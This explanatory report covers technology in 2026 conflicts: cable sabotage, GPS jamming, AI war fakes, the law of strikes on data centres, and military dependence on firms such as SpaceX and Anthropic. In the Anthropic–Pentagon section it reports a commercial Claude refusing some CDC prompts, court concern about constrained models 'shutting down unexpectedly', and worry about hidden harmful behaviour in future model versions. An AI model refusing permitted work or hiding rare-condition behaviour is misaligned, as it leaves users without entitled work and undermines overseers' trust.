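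Before the *Fitburg* verdict, officials from several countries around the Baltic and North seas told Martin's publication that their governments were increasingly confident the breaks were accidents. The industry's International Cable Protection Committee counts roughly 150 to 200 cable faults a year worldwide, most of them from fishing and anchors, so some breaks are expected in a busy, shallow sea. But Western officials say Russia's military tried to test new technology for disabling cables in 2026, according to Meduza's *Finnish court sentences Russian captain to 3.5 years* (2026). That would be evidence of Russian interest in cutting cables, but not of who caused any particular break. None of the published findings on the four ships mentions AI.

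### Interference with aircraft and ships

On 9 November 2026, seven aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had trouble with satellite navigation. All landed safely with help from controllers. Dutch air traffic control considered deliberate jamming plausible. *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026), from the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, blames Russian warships in the North Sea. The foundation campaigns for backups to satellite navigation, and its conclusion is an inference, not an official finding.

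Geometry supports part of that inference. The horizon formula for uncrewed boats applies to jamming signals too. An aircraft at 1,000 metres can receive a signal from an antenna 20 metres above the sea at a distance of up to about

4.1(√1,000 + √20) ≈ 148 km.

Russia's Kaliningrad region, a common suspect in Baltic jamming, is more than 1,000 km from Schiphol. A transmitter on the ground there could not normally have reached aircraft flying that low, so the source was probably much closer. It could have been on a ship, though the calculation does not show whose, or on land nearby.

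Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, describes similar doubt about the source of interference over Stockholm. An analyst suspected a ship that had switched off its tracker, while a Danish naval officer pointed mostly to Russia, and both could be right. In another case, a Finnair flight approaching Kuopio in Finland had to climb again but landed on time from a different direction.

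Russia jams satellite navigation partly to protect its cities and ports from Ukrainian drones, and the same signals can reach airliners across the border. Interference from Russia may therefore not be meant to disrupt civilian flights, although it would still endanger passengers.

Jamming affects ships on a larger scale near the Strait of Hormuz, with up to 1,000 affected each day, according to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills* (Harding, 2026). Harding attributes the increase in jamming to Iran and reports that shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation.

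EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites 36,253 interference events affecting aviation worldwide that the UN's aviation agency recorded from January 2023 to September 2024, or about 57 a day. It also cites a working group's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in one month. The figures aren't comparable because one event can affect many flights, and neither shows who was transmitting. Jamming and spoofing are much older than modern AI.

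### AI fakes in the Iran war

AI's role is much clearer in wartime propaganda. In the first days of the 2026 Iran war, an AI-generated video of an Iranian aircraft confronting an American warship drew more than seven million views on X. BBC Verify found another AI-generated video, with tens of millions of views, that showed Dubai's Burj Khalifa tower on fire.

Some of the fakes came from official or state-linked accounts, so they are fairly easy to attribute. Iran's embassy in Austria posted a fake image of a child's bloodstained backpack. The *Tehran Times*, a state-linked newspaper, published an AI-generated picture of damage to the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain. Iran had struck the headquarters, but the picture exaggerated the damage.

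Other accounts were probably run for money. X's head of product said that a man in Pakistan had hacked 31 accounts, given them names such as "Iran War Monitor" and posted AI-generated war videos. On 3 March X announced that users who posted AI images of armed conflict without labelling them would lose their share of its revenue for 90 days. Some false material came from video games and old footage of explosions in Ukraine and China rather than from AI.

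A fake video of the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* on fire reportedly fooled President Trump until a general told him the ship was undamaged. AI also cast doubt on real evidence. *The Guardian* reported that when users asked about a genuine photograph of graves for victims of the Minab school strike, Google's Gemini placed it in Turkey after an earthquake and xAI's Grok placed it in Jakarta during the pandemic.

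### Do the fakes change minds?

A video's view count does not measure its influence. The fake video of the Iranian aircraft received about 15,000 likes, or roughly one for every 470 views. A view may last only a second, and some viewers may have recognised that the video was fake.

Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested the persuasiveness of AI-written propaganda in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), a survey of 8,221 American adults. They took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns, probably Russian or Iranian, and had GPT-3, an early large language model, write articles making the same claims. Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read the GPT-3 versions. When a person improved the instructions or selected the best output, the AI articles could match the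 originals.

An increase of 19 percentage points is large, but the researchers gave everyone in the test groups an article and asked for opinions straight afterwards. In real life, most people never see a given piece of propaganda. If one person in a hundred read the article and agreement among those readers rose by 19 points, agreement in the whole population would rise by only about 0.19 points, and by less if the effect faded.

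An online influence campaign can produce a great deal of material without detectably changing opinion. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) linked survey answers from about 1,500 Americans to the Russian troll posts that had appeared in their Twitter feeds before the 2016 election. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. However, those posts predate today's AI, and a study of this size could miss small effects.

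AI seems to make propaganda easier to produce. Good evidence comes from Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025), who studied DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that began using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles in 2023. The site then published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, and a survey experiment with 880 Americans found that they were no less persuasive than before. These results do not show that the site reached a larger audience.

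Newer models may persuade better than GPT-3. In a 2025 experiment with nearly 77,000 British adults, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that training chatbots to persuade made them more persuasive but usually less accurate. A propagandist would still need to get people to talk to the chatbot, though a popular assistant would already have users.

### Watching cables and airspace

The Baltic has too many ships for a few patrol vessels to follow. In January 2025 a British-led group of northern European countries activated Nordic Warden, which uses AI to assess the risk each ship poses when it enters certain areas. It combines ships' broadcast positions with other data, including records of tankers that help Russia evade sanctions. Such software can flag a ship that slows down for no apparent reason, lingers over an undersea cable or stops broadcasting.

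False alerts matter less here than in targeting, because the first response can be a radio call. If 2,000 ships are at sea and the software wrongly flags 0.5% of them each day, staff would have to question ten crews a day. Савенко reports that the *Fitburg*'s crew raised the anchor after Finnish authorities warned them. Martin recounts that the *Eagle S*'s crew, however, falsely said both anchors were up, then dragged one for about 90 km more and cut four cables. A nearby camera could have shown sooner that an anchor was down.

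NATO has sent naval drones to the Baltic along with frigates and aircraft, according to MarineLink's *Finnish Police Suspect Four People in Subsea Cable Breach* (2026). In June 2025 Denmark began a trial with four uncrewed boats from the American company Saildrone, which use cameras, radar and AI to detect other vessels. The boats can stay at sea for months but can't board a ship or arrest its crew. There are no public figures on how many undersea cable breaks these systems have prevented.

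Small drones are hard to pick out on radar because they fly low and can resemble birds. Ukraine supplements its radars with thousands of microphones, and software uses the recordings to recognise and track drone engines. An American general said in 2024 that the network had about 9,500 sensors at $400 to $500 each. Together the sensors cost less than $5 million, a little more than one modern Patriot missile.

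### An expensive missile for a cheap drone

CSIS estimated in 2025 that one of Russia's Shahed-type attack drones costs about $35,000. The weapons that defenders can fire at it vary much more in price:

| Weapon | Approximate price | Price compared with the drone | Origin of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE missile | $4 million | 114 times | US Army budgets |
| AIM-9X air-to-air missile | $400,000 or more | At least 11 times | US defence budgets |
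| Merops interceptor drone, which uses AI guidance | $15,000 | 0.4 times | US Army officials |

These prices equal the cost per drone destroyed only if every shot hits. If each shot has a chance *p* of hitting and costs *M*, the average cost per drone destroyed is *M*/*p*. At a 50% chance, the air-to-air missiles would cost at least $800,000 per drone destroyed. NATO jets twice failed to shoot down a drone over Lithuania in November 2026, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026).

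The defender also has to consider the damage a drone could do, not just its price. Firing makes financial sense when *pD* is greater than *M*, where *p* is the missile's chance of hitting, *D* is the expected damage if nobody fires, and *M* is the missile's price. If a drone has a 10% chance of destroying a $50 million transformer, *D* is $5 million, and a $400,000 missile with a 50% chance of hitting is worth firing. An unarmed decoy over farmland may do almost no damage, but the crew often can't tell a decoy from an armed drone.

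A missile fired at a drone can also cause damage. After the September 2025 incursion, a Polish minister said that a missile from a Polish fighter had probably hit a house in the village of Wyryki. Waiting may therefore be the better choice. *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Poland's military authorised shooting down a Russian drone, then held fire when the drone turned east.

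Cheap interceptors lower the cost of shooting down drones, but their short range means a country needs many launch sites or good warning of the drone's route. They also can't replace Patriots, which are among the few weapons that can stop ballistic missiles. Every Patriot a country fires at a decoy leaves one fewer to stop those missiles, and factories may take years to replace it.

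## When may civilian infrastructure be attacked?

An armed force may attack a bridge, power plant or data centre only if it is a military objective. Even then, the attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive or if the attackers skip feasible precautions. The 2026 Iran war raised the question of when commercial data centres may be attacked, since one building can serve banks, hospitals and armies. The common term for such facilities, "dual-use infrastructure", has no legal force of its own.

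### The two-part test

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for attacking an object. The object must "make an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either condition is civilian.

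Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026), a primer by the law professor Michael Schmitt, explains the four ways an object can meet the first condition. A warplane qualifies by nature, and a bridge can qualify by location if losing it would cut off the enemy's supplies. An object qualifies by use if it is serving a military function now, and by purpose if reliable evidence shows that it is intended for military use in the future. The mere possibility of conversion is not enough. Most civilian infrastructure can qualify only through use or purpose, so it becomes civilian again when the military use ends and there is no good reason to expect more.

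The amount of civilian use does not affect this test. A power plant that supplies a command post contributes to military action even if households use nearly all its electricity. But the advantage from attacking it must be military, so damaging the economy or frightening voters into demanding peace does not count.

Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol, while Russia and Ukraine are. Customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as binding, applies to all five. It includes the two-part test, proportionality and precautions, but some other protections differ:

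| Subject | Russia and Ukraine | Iran, Israel and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Military objectives, proportionality and precautions | Treaty and custom | Custom |
| Attacking civilian objects in reprisal, to make an enemy stop breaking the law | The treaty forbids it | The United States disputes that custom forbids it, but strict conditions apply |
| Food, water and other things civilians need to survive | The treaty gives special protection | Mostly custom, according to the ICRC; the United States accepts only part of this |
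| Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations | The treaty allows very few attacks | Custom requires particular care |

### One data centre, two kinds of user

A commercial data centre near a port might store patient records for several hospitals and also run software that plans routes for an army's attack drones.

The enemy would need good evidence that this building runs the software now or soon will. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that it is not enough that the company has a contract with the army, or that the army trained an AI model there before the war. Under the prevailing view, the attacker must treat the building as civilian if doubt remains.

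Suppose the army's software plans 200 flights a day and restarts at a backup site after 30 minutes. Destroying the centre would then delay about four flights. Under Just Security's analysis, even this limited advantage is definite, so the centre could still be a military objective. However, the attacker would have little advantage to weigh against the civilian harm.

The layout partly determines whether the attacker can separate military from civilian uses. If the military servers are in a separate building, only that building is a military objective. If military and civilian servers share a building, most lawyers treat the whole building as the objective. Schmitt prefers a minority view that the rest of the building stays civilian if the attacker can hit only the military part. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* argues for assessing the buildings, servers and data separately.

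When assessing proportionality, the United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of an indivisible military objective. The ICRC does, and would also expect the attacker to take feasible steps to spare servers it can identify as civilian. A cyber operation that cut off only the army's access might be one such step.

Both sides of this dispute count foreseeable deaths and injuries outside the building. If the hospitals treat *N* emergency patients a day, the records are unavailable for *T* days and a share *r* of patients suffer serious harm as a result, the expected number harmed is

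*NTr*.

At 1,000 patients a day for ten days, one patient in 2,000 is five people. The law sets no ratio for weighing five patients against four delayed flights, but a commander would struggle to justify the attack. Inconvenience, such as losing access to a banking app, does not count as harm unless it leads to something like severe hunger. The law is unsettled on whether a computer system's loss of function counts as harm in itself.

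Attackers have to consider only the effects they can foresee, and cloud companies rarely disclose what a particular building hosts. A military planner might therefore not know that a data centre serves hospitals. But it would be unreasonable to assume that a large commercial data centre supported no essential services.

### The strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian Shahed drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone damaged a third AWS centre, in Bahrain, when it hit nearby. *Clouds of war* (2026), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), calls these the first documented deliberate attacks on commercial data centres. Russia's first cruise-missile targets in Ukraine in 2022 had included government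 data centres.

More attacks followed, and Millennium Post lists several that the press or Iranian media reported in the spring:

| Date in 2026 | Target | Attacker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Three AWS centres in the UAE and Bahrain | Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which claimed the attack | AWS confirmed the damage |
| 11 March | A data centre of the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran | Apparently the United States or Israel | Press report |
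| 1 April | AWS in Bahrain | Iran | Press report; AWS says a second group of its facilities there failed in April |
| 2 April | An Oracle data centre in Dubai | Iran, according to its state media | Iranian claim |
| 21 July | AWS in Bahrain, with cruise missiles | The Revolutionary Guard, which claimed to have destroyed it | Iranian claim, which satellite images reportedly support |

Iranian state television said the March strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. This reason undermines Iran's legal case, because an attacker must establish a target's role before striking it.

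The July attack was retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear power plant under construction, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*. The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted* reports that Iran also justified the attack by saying Amazon's platform supported the US military's use of AI. That could matter legally if the Bahrain centre itself provided such support. Retaliation could not make the centre a lawful target, because even the states that accept some reprisals allow them only against the state that broke the law.

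The first strikes disrupted food-delivery apps and, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*, banking and payments. According to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026), they also impaired two of the UAE's three availability zones and one in Bahrain. An availability zone is a group of data centres with its own power supply, and customers can keep copies of their data in several zones in case one fails. If accidents independently disabled each zone 1% of the time, two given zones would be down together only 0.01% of the time. This calculation does not apply in war, because an enemy can hit both zones on the same night.

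AWS said in September that it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or in one of its UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had moved by then, some using backups. Moving was harder for hospitals, banks and government agencies that had to keep their data inside the country, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. AFP quotes a 2025 AWS statement that Bahrain's government had more than 85% of its computing workload in the cloud, which shows how much it depended on such services but not how much it lost.

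Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military AI, told Euronews (2026) that the UAE site was very likely purely civilian, which would make the attack unlawful. Just Security's analysis does not reach a firm conclusion, because no public information shows whether any armed force used the three centres. American rules generally require contractors to store the government's data in the United States or on Defense Department premises, so military storage in the Gulf was unlikely. Running military AI there was more plausible, since a nearby data centre responds faster. Iran may have had secret evidence, but its stated reason suggests it was guessing.

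Such attacks have since spread to the war between Russia and Ukraine. In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres of Yandex, a Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Retaliation is no defence here either, because the protocol forbids both countries from attacking civilian objects in reprisal. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative count of 27 attacks by 17 October and warns that the pollution they cause is poorly understood.

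### Power systems in Ukraine

Russia began large-scale attacks on Ukraine's power system in October 2022. UN human rights monitors reported that Ukraine lost 9 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in the spring of 2024, about half of what it needs at its winter peak. In January 2026 President Zelensky said the country could generate 11 GW and needed 18. If *S* is the supply and *D* the demand, and everyone shares the shortage equally, each customer is without power for

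24(1 − *S*/*D*)

hours a day, or just over nine hours with Zelensky's figures. Importing 2 GW would cut this to under seven. In practice, hospitals and water pumps come first, so many homes wait longer.

Power cuts also stop lifts, water supplies and heating. In January 2026 Kyiv's mayor said that one attack had left nearly 6,000 apartment buildings, about half of those in the city, without heat in freezing weather.

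Some Ukrainian power stations may pass the two-part test, for instance if they supply arms factories or the railways that carry troops. The International Criminal Court has nevertheless issued arrest warrants for three senior Russian officers and a former defence minister over strikes on the electricity system, according to the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks*. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the attacks hit civilian objects, and that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive even where a site might have been a military objective. No court has yet tried these accusations.

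Ukraine has attacked Russia's oil industry, power grid and ports. The Public International Law & Policy Group (2025), which takes Ukraine's side, estimates that strikes on refineries cut Russia's refining capacity by 10 to 17%, and considers the strikes lawful because the industry fuels Russia's forces. The test still applies to each refinery separately, though a refinery that supplies the army easily meets it.

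Oil for export is more contentious. The United States holds that an object can qualify as a military objective by sustaining the enemy's war effort, which would include oil whose sale pays for the war. Most states and scholars reject this view because nearly any profitable business would then become a lawful target.

Attacks on infrastructure also spread in the Iran war. Iran struck desalination plants in Kuwait, which gets about 90% of its drinking water from desalination. Israel struck the South Pars gas field, which supplies most of Iran's domestic gas. The American ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, said in April that infrastructure used to move military hardware is "absolutely a legitimate target". Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* argues that this is only partly correct because such use is one factor among several. Grif, of the Center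 for Civilians in Conflict, objects more broadly that even lawful attacks can do too much damage if armies treat essential services as targets whenever they can assert a military reason.

### What cheap drones changed

Power plants and data centres do not move, so drones can hit them without AI. The main change is that drones make these attacks cheaper. At $35,000 each, the roughly 55,000 one-way attack drones that Russia launched in 2025 would have cost about $1.9 billion. The same money would have bought about 1,900 cruise missiles, even at the low price of $1 million each.

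A cruise missile carries much more explosive than a drone and is harder to shoot down. But a million dollars buys 28 drones, and if defences stop 85% of them, about four still get through. These can hit four different sites, or strike a substation that engineers have just repaired, while the defender has to protect hundreds of sites at once.

Small warheads could in principle reduce civilian harm by damaging one part of a site and sparing the homes nearby. However, an army with few missiles has to save them for its most valuable targets, and cheap drones make it easier to attack less valuable ones too.

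### Are data an object?

A cyber operation could erase hospitals' records but leave every server working. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilian objects, so it matters whether the records count as objects.

The majority view in the Tallinn Manual, a leading study of the law on cyber operations, is that data are not objects because they are intangible. Under this view, erasing data counts as an attack only if it has further effects, such as injuring patients or disabling equipment. Israel also holds that only tangible things are objects. One practical argument for this view is that if all data were objects, deleting an enemy's propaganda post might be an unlawful attack on a civilian object.

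Supporters of a broader definition reply that the treaty's drafters used "object" to mean a thing rather than an aim, and were not thinking about computers. They point out that under a narrower one, an army could erase a country's tax, land and bank records without breaking this rule. The ICRC argues that essential civilian data need protection and that replacing paper files with digital ones should not reduce that protection, but it has not proposed treating every file as an object. It also says that the separate duty to protect medical services covers medical data.

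The broader definition could also endanger civilians. UNIDIR raises the possibility that, if military data can be a military objective, a belligerent could use that to justify bombing the building that holds them. Even under the narrow definition, Amazon's damaged servers in the Gulf would count as objects, but the customer data lost with them would not.

### Does one server expose a whole network?

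The test applies to each object, not to a whole company, network or industry. If the army uses one of a cloud provider's 12 data centres, that alone does not make the other 11 targets.

Cloud software can move a task to another building within minutes. A backup data centre could qualify as a military objective by purpose if there is reliable evidence that the army's software will restart there, but the mere ability to run the software is not enough. Military and civilian users of a satellite network, such as the one hackers disrupted in 2022, are harder to separate because they may share both the satellite and its control system.

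Ukraine's July 2026 strikes on two warehouses of Wildberries, a Russian online retailer, killed eight employees and raised the same issue. Zelensky said the warehouses supplied parts for drones. They would be military objectives if they regularly sent such parts to the armed forces, but civilian if they merely stocked electronics that anyone could buy. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* points to an operation against the retailer's payment systems and contact centres, announced as part of the same campaign. Those have nothing to do with drone parts, which suggests the target was the whole company.

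### Civilians who report targets by phone

Since 2022 Ukrainians have been able to use a government chatbot called eVorog to report Russian troops, and an app called ePPO to report passing drones and missiles. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause military harm, death, injury or destruction, would cause that harm directly, and is done in support of one side against the other.

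Someone who sends a tank's position to gunners waiting to fire at it probably meets all three conditions. Uploading a photograph that analysts may study next week probably does not, because the link to any attack is too remote. Reports of incoming drones are harder to classify because they can help air defences destroy a weapon but also help warn civilians, and each may be only one of many signals the defenders receive.

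According to the ICRC, civilians who take part in hostilities regain protection from attack when they stop. If sending a report takes 20 seconds, the enemy has hardly any time to lawfully attack the sender. The United States objects that this lets people who repeatedly take part regain protection between acts. The ICRC's view is safer for bystanders, since soldiers cannot tell from a distance whether someone holding a phone is reporting a tank or calling a relative. Governments that create these apps could reduce the danger by limiting them to air-raid warnings and telling users about the legal risk.

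### Separating military from civilian systems

Armies and governments must also protect civilians under their own control, as far as feasible, from the effects of enemy attacks. ICRC's *Before the fighting begins* (2026) says states should consider civilian protection when they plan where to put military objectives. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) likewise argues that peacetime decisions about data centres may determine how much danger civilians face in a war.

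The safest arrangement is for armed forces to have their own data centres. South Korea has one, and when North Korea attacked it, civilian data and services were unaffected. Armed forces can also rent commercial equipment in separate buildings, such as the self-contained modules that Amazon offers the Pentagon. If they have to share a building, they can at least avoid one that holds health or banking data.

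Separation is expensive because military demand varies. An army that needs 200 servers on an average day and 1,000 during an offensive has to buy 1,000, and 80% of them sit idle most of the time. A commercial provider can rent its idle servers to other customers. Israel argues that cloud companies also provide capabilities that state-owned centres can't match. An enemy can also identify a military data centre more easily, so the army may have to spend more on defending it.

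These costs are a reason to start with the services whose failure could kill people. Separation would not protect them from an enemy that ignores the law or misidentifies a building, so hospitals also need copies of their records elsewhere. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine changed its law to let government agencies store data abroad, and the copies stored there helped them keep working after Russian missiles hit a government data centre.

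## How far do armed forces depend on private technology companies?

Armed forces rent much of their communications, data storage and AI from private companies, and Ukraine could hardly run its drone war without SpaceX. How much power this gives a company depends on the technology. SpaceX can remotely cut off service to a Starlink terminal, but Anthropic cannot access a copy of its Claude model once the Pentagon has installed it on a classified network.

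### Who can switch off what

| What the company supplies | Can it switch it off? | Can it alter it? | How can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications, such as Starlink | Yes, by account, place or speed | Yes, through software updates | Decline to cover an area |
| Hosting in a commercial cloud | Yes, by closing an account or service | Yes, though it may not see the customer's data | Decline a customer or a use |
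| Integration software, such as Maven | Depends on the contract and installation | Mainly through updates | Stop maintaining it |
| An AI model on a classified network | Not in Claude's case | Only by supplying a new model | Withhold new versions; the model may also decline a request |
| Commercial parts | Usually not | Usually not | Stop selling, though resellers may continue |

The Pentagon probably depends more on Palantir, which makes the integration software Maven, than on any one maker of AI models. It can replace the language model inside Maven and keep the map, the data connections and the trained users, but replacing Maven would mean rebuilding the map and connections and retraining the users. This dependence is easy to overlook because Palantir rarely refuses requests. In August 2025 the US Army combined 75 contracts into one agreement with the company, worth up to $10 billion over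 ten years.

Companies often have too little control over where their parts end up. RUSI reported in 2022 that 27 Russian weapons and other military systems contained at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, most of them American. Chips such as the Nvidia modules in Russian drones can pass through several resellers, so the maker may not know the final buyer. The Chinese drone maker DJI suspended sales to both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept getting its drones.

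A government can cut off parts more effectively than a company can. After China imposed sanctions on the American drone maker Skydio in October 2024, Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to ration batteries to one per drone.

### Starlink in Ukraine

In the best-known Starlink episode of the war, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to enable coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He said that SpaceX would otherwise have been complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk wrongly said that he had secretly told engineers to turn coverage off to stop the attack. Coverage there had never been on, and Isaacson corrected the error within days of an excerpt appearing.

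In July 2025, Reuters reported a different decision, citing three people familiar with the order. They said that in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk told an engineer to cut service in areas including parts of the Kherson region. At least 100 terminals lost their connection. A Ukrainian military official said the outage stalled an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav, although Ukraine later took the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts. If the report is right, Musk interrupted a service that troops were using in battle, which Isaacson's corrected account does not show.

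CNN reported that another outage, in October 2022, took 1,300 of the Ukrainian military's Starlink terminals offline because Ukraine could not pay the monthly fee of $2,500 each. The total, $3.25 million a month, was small by the standards of the war. The Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine in 2023.

SpaceX has also limited how Ukraine uses Starlink. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had acted to restrict the use of Starlink to control drones because it had never meant the service to be a weapon. The dispute in late 2026 over speed limits on Ukraine's Starshield connections raised the same problem, though SpaceX denied having changed anything. A software fault caused the worldwide outage of July 2025, and no contract or promise from Musk could have prevented it.

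The company's home government may also influence whether armed forces keep access to its services. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal. Musk denied the report.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

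That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

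On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

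Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving those that relied on them up to six months. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, according to the company's court brief (Anthropic, 2026). Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

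The phase-out let American forces keep using Claude in the Iran war, which began the day after the ban. Replacing it took about seven months. A Pentagon memorandum of 5 March allowed 180 days for the change, until 1 September. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

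### Who should set the limits?

The government argues that elected officials and their appointees should decide how to use a lawful military tool. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their tools will work, and a commander under attack would hardly have time to wait for a company's approval. Michael said Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to a restriction.

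Anthropic's Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, the government might lawfully buy millions of people's location records, but compiling them all into a file on each person would require software. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch suppliers.

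Limiting the military to "lawful" uses could still allow fully autonomous weapons, because American policy does not require a human in the loop and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. A company's own limits are no more permanent, since a new owner or chief executive can drop them. Congress could settle both questions by statute, which would meet the government's objection to unelected executives setting limits and give Anthropic's concerns the force of law.

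The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had smaller practical stakes than either side's language suggested. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract. The company could not see or block the Pentagon's prompts, so it could not veto an operation and could hardly detect a breach. The drones that select targets in Ukraine also run small onboard vision models rather than a large language model such as Claude.

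### What the courts decided

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because each law has its own route for appeals.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Suspended one designation and the ban on contractors |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Declined to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Struck down the first designation and blocked the wider bans |
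| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the second designation, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but not to punish Anthropic across the whole government and its contractors. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

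Lin's ruling is most useful for its technical findings. Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. The company submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a deployed model. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly add something harmful to a future version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, but tests may miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, which is a real risk with any such model. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than the others, but argued that the company was different because the Pentagon could no longer trust it.

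The appeals court in Washington gave the Pentagon more deference. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make important operations fail. This does not necessarily contradict Lin's finding that Anthropic has no off switch, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix. Testing with realistic military requests would be the obvious way to find such refusals in advance.

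Together, the rulings let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its own sensitive purchases but do not let it make contractors drop the company from unrelated work. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

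### Other refusals, and the companies that agreed

In 2018, after about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also pledged not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that pledge in February 2025.

In August 2025, *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. In September, Microsoft said its review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and it disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The company said it had not looked at the customer's data, which helps explain why it learned of the problem from journalists.

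| Company | What it refused | What the customer did |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | To renew its Maven contract | Gave the work to others, including Palantir |
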